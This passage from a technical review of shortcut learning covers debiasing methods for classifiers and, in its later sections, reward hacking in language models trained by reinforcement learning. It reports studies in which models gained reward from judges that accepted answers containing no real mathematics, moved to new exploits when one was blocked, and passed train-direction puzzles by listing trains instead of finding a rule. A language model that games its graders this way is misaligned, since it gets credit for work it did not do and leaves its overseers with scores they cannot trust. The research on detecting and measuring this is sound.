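To test whether the simple method caused the delay, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences where token frequencies gave no useful information. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the simple solution "may delay" the better one. Changing the sequences also changes the task, which is one reason for caution. For example, two tokens are equally common in the long run only if each is equally likely to be followed by itself, so the transformer has one probability to estimate instead of two.

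Their mathematical analysis also suggests that the plateau occurs partly because the two layers depend on each other, even though the transformer still makes plenty of errors to learn from. In a simplified model, the first gradient step moves the second layer towards the right solution but gives the first layer almost no information about looking one token back. The first layer gets a useful signal only after the second has started to improve. Meanwhile, the first layer's early bias towards the current token produces the frequency method.

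Learning a simple rule does not always slow the learning of a better one. Edelman and colleagues contrast their result with earlier theory in which simple partial solutions speed up learning. The earlier theory may apply to reading comprehension, where looking for a person to answer a "who" question is the first step towards choosing the right person.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network represents the harder feature but does not use it, changing how the output layer weighs the features should be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on four datasets with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They first trained a network normally, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every combination of label and shortcut. They repeated the last-layer training for ten random balanced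 subsets and averaged the weights.

Besides the bird photographs and celebrity portraits, they used sentence pairs from MNLI, where words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other. The fourth task was to recognise toxic online comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are correlated with the label. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after retraining, and the last column gives it for group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on the group where it is least accurate.

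| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after | Worst group with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| Portraits | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 77.7 |
| Online comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 69.9 |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly how the network weights its features, not the features themselves. The comparison with group DRO supports this, since changing only the last layer did about as well as training the whole network to avoid the shortcut, except on the sentence pairs. The 41-point gain on the portraits probably overstates the benefit, since it would be only about 16 points against the better-tuned baseline of Puli and colleagues.

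*Complexity Matters* explains how the method works. In a network trained on the bird photographs, 135 units in the last layer were important for recognising the bird and 72 for the background, but only 6 were important for both. A new output layer can therefore reduce the influence of one group without losing the other. In the task with strings of +1s and −1s, before retraining, the average weight on units for the intended rule was 1.6 times that on units for the shortcut. Afterwards, it was 57 times.

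### Features that came from pretraining

All the networks in the table had been pretrained, so they may have learned the harder feature before they were trained on data with the shortcut. The clearest case is an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on bird photographs where the background always matched the bird. With mismatched backgrounds, it got only 38.4% right in its worst group. On plain grey backgrounds it got 94% right, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could recognise the birds very well, although no training photograph had required it to ignore the background.

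But according to *Complexity Matters*, networks trained from scratch on the bird photographs fail to learn the birds' features at all, while pretrained networks often represent the intended feature well from the start. The bird result therefore shows that training on a shortcut can leave an existing skill intact but unused, though not that a network will learn the skill alongside the shortcut. The image pairs with 95% or 99% agreement are better evidence of such learning, because those networks had no pretraining.

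Pretraining also makes it harder to say which feature is the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when they reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading clue. The network learned the background well but relied on the bird when the two conflicted. The usual claim that networks prefer backgrounds for their simplicity cannot explain this.

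### Where retraining falls short

A new last layer can use only what the earlier layers pass on. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture, such as fur, rather than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 went by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images altered to make texture useless, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer alone therefore could not remove most of the preference for texture.

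*Complexity Matters* reports a similar limit on image pairs designed to be difficult. The network had to tell cats from dogs, and the car or truck paired with each animal indicated the right answer 95% of the time. On balanced test images, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from about 69% to 78%. A network trained without the shortcut reached 85%, so retraining closed a little over half the gap. On a difficult artificial task, it closed less than a third.

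Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Higher accuracy on that group therefore does not prove that the new layer has stopped using the shortcut.

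When retraining gives a poor result, the network may still represent the harder feature in its middle layers and lose it before the output. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) finds that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last one when new data differ from the training data. Researchers would therefore have to search every layer to show that a skill is blocked.

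It is also unclear why retraining works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025) notes that it can help even when the held-out examples have the same kind of imbalance as the training set. The paper first proposed that retraining counteracts neural collapse, a late stage of training in which a network's internal values become nearly identical for all examples of a class. Its experiments did not support this. If imbalanced data can produce part of the improvement, not all of it comes from teaching the output layer that the shortcut is unreliable.

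These results limit how much premise 3 can explain. If a network trained from scratch represents the harder feature, then enough training signal must have reached that feature, even if the network still answers by the shortcut. This happened with the image pairs where the digit gave the right answer 99% of the time. BiDAF learned nearly everything from its training questions, so a weak signal could have blocked or delayed its ability to recognise paraphrases. BERT may have had some of that ability from pretraining and left it unused. Retraining each model's output layer on hard questions would have tested this directly, but Lai and colleagues did not do so.

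## Whether removing the shortcut's advantages changes what is learned

Retraining the last layer requires examples that someone has already sorted by label and shortcut. Several other remedies try to find the hard examples automatically. Each relies on a premise of the argument, so how well it works is evidence about that premise. If shortcuts take little capacity to learn, a model too small for the intended skill should learn mostly shortcuts, and its mistakes should identify the hard examples. If models learn shortcuts early, the mistakes of a briefly trained model should also identify the hard examples. If the hard examples supply too little training signal, giving them more weight should help.

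Researchers usually judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group of test examples it gets wrong most often, such as waterbirds on land.

### What a small model learns

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, on the sentence pairs of MNLI. It scored 67%, compared with 84% for the much larger BERT. On the HANS test pairs, in which the two sentences share most of their words, TinyBERT almost always answered that the second sentence follows from the first. It was right on 99.8% of the pairs where the second sentence does follow, but on only 0.4% of the others.

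The researchers also sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 86% of them, it had treated either a negation word as a sign of contradiction or shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. But it had also learned more than shortcuts, since it scored 47% on MNLI pairs chosen so that the second sentence alone doesn't give the answer away. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

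To train BERT, they froze TinyBERT and added its scores to BERT's, a technique called product of experts. Training adjusts BERT so that the combined answer is right, and at test time BERT answers alone. With two possible answers, let w be TinyBERT's margin and m BERT's. The push on BERT's score is

1 / (1 + e^(m + w))

| TinyBERT's probability for the right answer | w | Push when BERT is undecided (m = 0) | Margin BERT needs to bring the push down to 0.01 |
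|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.99 | 9.2 |

BERT therefore learns almost nothing from pairs that TinyBERT has already solved, and a great deal from those it gets confidently wrong.

This raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where it works. The average over both halves rose by only about six points, which means much of the gain came from predicting entailment less often. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

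The results depend heavily on the size of the small helper model. With a helper of 41 million parameters, BERT scored 97% on pairs where the overlap rule fails, 3% on pairs where it works, and 28% on ordinary pairs, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned the reverse of the shortcut. A larger helper solves more pairs without the shortcut, so training puts little pressure on BERT to learn to do the same.

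Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. Their small models had up to half as many parameters as the large ones. When they trained and froze a small model before training the large one, the large model always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance. They concluded that the small models had probably learned far more than the shortcut.

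Their solution was to train both models together on the loss

loss of the combined answer + 0.2 × loss of the small model alone

The second term encourages the small model to handle any pattern it can, which leaves the more complex patterns to the large one. An added constraint discourages the two models from using the same information. On questions about pictures, where the most common answers differed between training and test, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for a method that used prior knowledge of the shortcut. On animal photographs with the most misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.0%, compared with 87.7% for a method that used such knowledge.

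When Clark and colleagues used two models of the same size, the method did poorly, often worse than ordinary training. The method therefore needed the difference in capacity, which is consistent with premise 1. But part of the gain on questions about pictures came from letting the small model rule out unlikely answers. The rule that "how many" calls for a number is simple, but a model also needs it to answer properly.

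Smaller models also don't always rely more on shortcuts. *DeNetDM* (2024) argues that deeper networks are more inclined to learn shortcuts than shallow ones, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' findings. Its method trains a deep and a shallow network together and treats the deep one as the shortcut learner. It then uses both to help train another deep network, because the shallow one cannot capture the full complexity of the intended features. So premise 1 may hold when resources are measured in parameters but fail when they are measured in layers.

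### What a briefly trained model learns

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a second copy of BERT as the helper and limited its training instead of its size. They first checked that BERT learns an artificial shortcut early. They attached a digit to 30% of the MNLI pairs, and in up to 90% of these the digit indicated the correct label. Within 10,000 steps, BERT was right on nearly all test pairs with a correct digit and wrong on nearly all with a misleading one.

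For the real shortcuts, they trained the helper with three passes over 2,000 pairs. They then weighted each pair by 1 − p when training the main model, where p is the probability the helper gave to the right answer. A pair with p = 0.95, for example, counts for 0.05. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%. On PAWS, the F1 score rose from 17.6 to 69.9 for question pairs with different meanings, but fell from 48.7 to 43.7 for pairs with the same meaning.

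Because these weights discard useful training signal, Utama and colleagues also tried gradually making them more equal during training. When the weights were almost equal by the end, scores on PAWS fell back to those of ordinary training. BERT therefore adopted the shortcut even though the weights had discouraged this at the start. This counts against the argument that BERT relies on the shortcut because it learns the shortcut first. However, the test isn't conclusive, because the shortcut examples regained weight throughout training, not just at the end.

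In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested whether a misleading feature does harm only when it is easier to learn. They trained networks on images of coloured digits in which colour and digit agreed 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on images where colour and digit no longer agreed, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the misleading digits did it no harm. This supports premise 1, although Kirichenko and colleagues found no such asymmetry between birds and backgrounds in pretrained networks.

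The order of learning also matched premise 2. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on hard examples first rose and began to fall only once the loss on shortcut examples was near zero. When the digit was the misleading feature, the two losses followed almost the same curve.

Their method, also called Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side:

1. The first network uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, which multiplies the usual push by p^q. If q is 0.5, an example at probability 0.81 keeps 90% of its push, and one at 0.01 keeps 10%. The network therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy.
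2. Each example gets the weight L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks.
3. The second network takes a training step with these weights, and the process repeats with the next batch.

Suppose the second network assigns a probability of 50% to each of two answers. The example's weight is 0.01 if the first network assigns the right answer a probability of 99%, and 0.87 if it assigns that answer 1%. When colour indicated the correct digit in 99.5% of the training images, the method raised accuracy on digits with misleading colours from 28.2% to 63.5%.

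Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure. They train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on data in which each listed example appears many times and every other example once. They compared this with Learning from Failure on the four tasks that Kirichenko and colleagues later used:

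| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Learning from Failure | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Portraits | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Online comments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

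On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. The gain from Just Train Twice on the portraits would be only about 8 points over the better-tuned baseline of Puli and colleagues. Balancing the two labels works about as well as group DRO on the comments.

The first network misclassified 87.5% of the hard examples, the waterbirds on land. These made up 1.2% of the training photographs but 19.1% of its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues replaced each photograph in the list of mistakes with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86%). The method therefore works by rebalancing the groups, and it doesn't matter which photographs from each group are used. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented among the mistakes, probably because waterbirds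 are the rarer class. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so the method corrects for more than shortcuts.

"Early" is a fairly loose term here. On the bird photographs, the first network gave the most useful list after 40 to 60 passes, and both shorter and longer training made the result worse. The evidence shows that networks fit most shortcut examples much earlier than they fit all the hard ones, but not that they learn the shortcut before anything else.

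### Giving hard examples more weight

The two-feature classifier shows what the extra weight does. As before, the shortcut is right on 90% of the examples and twice as strong as the core feature, which is always right. If each hard example counts k times, the first pushes are

push on the shortcut weight = 0.9 − 0.1k

push on the core weight = ½(0.9 + 0.1k)

As training continues, the core weight grows without limit, while the shortcut weight settles at ¼ log(9/k), where the hard and shortcut examples push it equally in opposite directions.

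| k | First push on the shortcut weight | First push on the core weight | Where the shortcut weight settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 1.45 | −0.20 |

At k = 9, the two kinds of example balance and the classifier never uses the shortcut. At k = 20, it learns to go against the shortcut. But the core weight keeps growing, so the shortcut weight matters less and less, and all four classifiers end up making almost the same decisions.

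Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Networks trained with different weights gave the same label to 82% of test pictures, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points (78%).

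The effect faded in these networks because they could fit every training example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1 and found that the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes. In Vo's artificial data, the effect lasted when a linear model could not separate the classes, because the model had to get some examples wrong and the weights influenced which ones.

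The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effects of the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually train BERT for three or four. A penalty on large network weights preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Just Train Twice and similar methods therefore need early stopping or strong regularisation. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than hard examples, but in the portrait experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, equal group weights also failed to stop large networks from relying on the shortcut.

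This counts against the version of premise 3 in which the only problem is that hard examples have too little influence on training. Extra weight gives them more influence, but a network that can memorise them may still keep the shortcut. Counting one photograph fifty times also adds no new evidence about what waterbirds look like.

Removing shortcut examples has a more lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton found that deleting pictures from one class changed the trained network's answers, and that weighting the remaining pictures could not undo the change.

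### Choosing a tenth of the data

A method from 2026 removes most of the training set without knowing the groups. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, first train two networks to score the examples:

1. The first network learns the shortcut. After each pass, an example's weight becomes e^(−loss/median loss), so the examples it fits best count most in the next pass.
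2. The second network trains with the frozen first network's log-probabilities added to its scores, much as BERT trained with TinyBERT. This pushes it towards the intended feature.
3. Each example gets two scores, its average loss over training in each network. Fazla and Hashemi use average loss as a cheap substitute for a measure of how far a network has to memorise an example.
4. A clustering algorithm uses the first network's losses to separate likely hard examples from likely shortcut examples.
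5. The method selects likely hard examples up to the chosen limit. If there is room left, it adds shortcut examples whose second scores cover the full range from easy to difficult.

An ordinary network then trains on the selected examples alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the selection is a tenth of the data. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more photograph collections.

| Dataset | Ordinary training on everything | Random tenth | Tenth balanced with known groups | Tenth chosen by the method |
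|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The random tenth shows that having less data does not help by itself. On the birds and cars, a random selection balanced using known groups did about as well as the method, so balance probably explains most of the gain. The scores may improve on balancing alone on the other two datasets, though the balanced result for the digits varied by about 14 points between runs. Average accuracy on the birds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

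The digits also show that hard examples need not be close to a majority. Colour predicted the correct label for 99.5% of the training images, so even if a tenth of the images included every hard example, only about 5% of that tenth would be hard.

The method assumes that the shortcut dominates early learning. Fazla and Hashemi prove that the average loss on hard examples first rises while the loss on shortcut examples falls, provided that

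βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ measure the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of shortcut examples. The inequality is the same condition as for the two-feature classifier, with β in place of squared strength. The proof covers only the start of training in a very wide network with separate parts for the two features. When the inequality fails, early losses may not distinguish the groups.

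Choosing examples by early mistakes alone works less consistently. In the same experiments, Fazla and Hashemi selected the tenth of examples with the largest prediction errors early in training. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on the birds but only 35.2% on MetaShift, well below ordinary training.

Some methods help even when the training set has no hard examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that Learning from Failure raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 64.9% to 79.1% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training photographs, and from 46.4% to 61.5% when it matched in all of them. Perhaps photographs with unclear backgrounds partly took the place of hard examples.

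### Mislabelled examples and missing group labels

A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" also has a high loss early in training, because networks tend to fit random labels late. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 examples are hard and 20 have wrong labels, and that a briefly trained network gets exactly these 30 wrong. If each of the 30 then counts 50 times as much as any other example, the mislabelled ones make up about 40% of the total weight and the hard ones about 20%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a reweighting method for data with both shortcuts and wrong labels.

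Most of these methods also need group labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set to choose settings such as the number of passes. When they tuned for average accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the portraits, both lower than with ordinary training. For the birds, 119 labelled validation photographs were enough, but halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Labelling even a few photographs still requires knowing what the shortcut is. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also counts Just Train Twice among the methods that depend on validation group labels. Fazla and Hashemi list their own method as needing none.

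Automatic labels cannot yet reliably replace true labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method for producing them, but on some datasets the labels were too poor to use. On the others, the results of one correction method sometimes differed by more than 10 points from those with true labels.

A high worst-group score can also depend on which hard examples the test set contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of examples within the smallest group of portraits. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, a leading method, then dropped by about 34.7%.

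A briefly trained model can reveal only the shortcuts that it learns early. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that Just Train Twice assumes shortcuts are learned early, and that theory has not yet justified this assumption. *Complexity Matters* found that such methods struggle unless the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. On the RACE exam questions, BERT relied first on lexical overlap and only later on the word "and". A helper model stopped early in that training would flag the questions that overlap gets wrong, and could miss the shortcut that BERT eventually relies on.

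## Shortcuts in language models trained by reward

The networks described so far learned mostly from labels, so every training example came with its right answer. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model has to produce the answers itself and gets only a score for each one. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each prompt goes through three steps:

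1. The model writes several answers to the prompt, often eight.
2. An automatic grader scores each answer, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The grader may compare the final answer with a reference, run a program against tests, or be another language model. A shortcut here is an output that the grader accepts even though the model has not done the task. Researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking.

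As with labelled data, what counts as a shortcut depends on the intended skill. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, give the example of testing candidate solutions. This is legitimate where trying candidates is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, but it is a shortcut if the problem requires a derivation and the model stops at the first candidate that fits.

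### A shortcut has to turn up before training can reinforce it

Training by reward changes what makes a shortcut hard to learn. With labelled training, a model can learn a rule even if it would almost never produce the right answers itself, because the labels supply them. A reward can reinforce only answers the model has written, so the model can fail to learn a shortcut that is trivial to carry out if it rarely or never writes answers that use it. If a model writes 256 answers per training step and produces a certain output once in 10,000 answers, that output appears on average about once every 39 steps.

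Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the expected number of rewards per step, which they call exposure, determines which shortcut a model finds first. They calculated exposure by multiplying how often the model produces an output, how often the grader accepts it, and the number of answers per step.

Researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using another language model's judgments as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but some judges accept. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 problems, and how often the model produced that kind in 4,000 sampled answers.

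Without intervention, the model produced the 14 kinds of pattern in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded one only about every 36 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. They made three starting models this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Together, the patterns made up about a quarter of the examples.

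The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in six runs, and the sampling rate alone in two.

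In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together took up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of its two factors pointed to the other. Two of these runs looked like this before training:

| Run | Pattern | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
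| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

Exposure predicted the first pattern in all six runs. Pattern B lost in the first run but won in the second with the same judge, so how attractive a shortcut is depends on the model as well as the judge.

Exploitation appeared in all three runs with planted patterns against the most vulnerable judge, but in none of the three matching runs with an unseeded model. The study therefore shows which shortcut a model takes up when it already produces several at a noticeable rate, not how it would come to produce them. The unseeded runs also covered only 300 steps. In the seeded runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. If that relation held at the unseeded model's exposure, which is far below anything the researchers tested, exploitation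 would take over 10,000 steps.

Blocking one shortcut did little to prevent exploitation. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited before. The model exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

In six runs, a second shortcut spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Lyu and colleagues explain this by the way training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Early on, most answers in a group are ordinary attempts, and the pattern that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once that pattern fills most of the group, the average rises to its acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. BERT also switched shortcuts on the RACE exam questions, from lexical overlap to a single word.

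### What one reward is worth

GRPO turns scores into advantages, which determine how strongly training pushes each answer up or down:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the grader accepts a share q of eight answers. The average is then q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so an accepted answer has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

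If only one of the eight is accepted, q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. If six are accepted, it is 0.54. (Some versions divide by a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and 0.58.)

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer | Size of the group's update, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 66% |
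| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 | 87% |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 66% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0% |

The last column follows from a result for scores of 0 and 1, which Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update from one group is the difference between the average gradients of its accepted and rejected answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. A group with one accepted answer therefore moves the model no more than a group with seven. But when only one answer is accepted, it alone determines what the update reinforces, whether it is a solution or a shortcut.

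The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight answers will be all right or all wrong, compared with under 1% for a prompt it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems.

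*DAPO* (2025) introduced a training recipe that discards these groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. When the researchers added this filter as the last of several changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on difficult prompts, the filter strengthens the penalty on wrong answers far more than the reward for right ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the remaining groups also underestimate the advantage of correct answers on such prompts. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, a correct answer's advantage would be about 9.9 when calculated from the model's true success rate, but it is at most 2.47 when calculated from a group of eight.

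When a model can't solve a prompt, that prompt gives no training signal until the grader accepts one of the model's answers. If the first accepted answer uses a shortcut, training rewards the shortcut, and no correct answer in the same group of sampled answers is rewarded alongside it. If the model always uses a shortcut that the grader always accepts, every answer in a group gets the same reward, so training has no differences to learn from.

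### Why difficult prompts encourage shortcuts

With labelled data, adding hard examples discourages a shortcut, but in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. They sorted problems by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. Problems solved once or twice went into the hard pool, and those solved five to seven times went into the easy pool. They then compared twelve pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in the pool used. In seven pairs, only the run on hard prompts led to exploitation, and no pair showed the reverse.

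The two results are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. In a labelled dataset, a hard example is one that the shortcut gets wrong, so its label counts against the shortcut. A hard prompt is one that the model seldom solves, and the grader may accept the shortcut there as readily as anywhere else. In this study, the judges accepted 14.7% of the patterns on each pool. The hard prompts therefore provided no evidence against the shortcut, and the model produced few correct answers to them that could be rewarded instead.

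That competition matters because a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers. Lyu and colleagues express its average advantage as proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where f is the pattern's acceptance rate and q the acceptance rate of the group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers on hard prompts and about 65% on easy ones. A pattern with a 50% acceptance rate therefore scores 0.75 on hard prompts and −0.31 on easy ones, where training drives it out. This explains why patterns with high exposure still went nowhere on the easy pool.

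Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the effect but doesn't create it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this division as a source of bias between questions of different difficulty. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, an accepted answer would still have been worth about twice as much on hard prompts as on easy ones. Their comparison is limited because the two pools also came from different mixtures of sources, and because it involves only one small model.

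In most tests of trained models, shortcuts become more common as problems get harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models puzzles with a planted way to cheat, and cheating rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. Ren and colleagues judged how models had reached their answers on mathematics and science problems. Invalid shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on HLE, a collection of very difficult questions. These tests show when trained models use shortcuts, which may differ from when models learn those shortcuts during training.

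*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite on programming tasks. Models hacked the reward less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems, and the paper suggests that the harder problems also made the hack more difficult to carry out. If so, difficulty favours a shortcut only when the shortcut stays easy as the task gets harder. The empty answers in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues fit this condition, because they are as easy to write for a hard problem as for an easy one.

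### Graders that check only the outcome

Some shortcuts don't depend on a judge's mistakes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that explains the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". The grader checks whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains shown, so a model can pass without finding a rule. It can simply list the eastbound trains, which is memorisation written in the answer instead of stored in the weights.

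They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different graders. One used the check just described. The other renamed all the trains before applying the model's rule, so that a list of names failed while a real rule still worked. With the first grader, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the training score kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero. Because only the grader differed, this is strong evidence that the first grader caused the shortcut, although there was only one run of each kind.

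This model developed the shortcut without anyone planting it, unlike the model Lyu and colleagues trained. Helff and colleagues do not report how often it produced such lists at the start, so it may already have done so occasionally. Length of training also seems to matter. Olmo-3 32B used no such shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13. Ten of the 13 were on the harder half of the puzzles.

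Open-ended tasks have no single outcome to check, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria against which a language model grades each answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had newly credited. With the weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on the medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

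A better grader solved only part of the problem. Even when the strong grader was used in training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness and had become worse in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. If a rubric omits an important quality, even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly will reward answers that lack that quality.

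### Predicting when reward hacking starts

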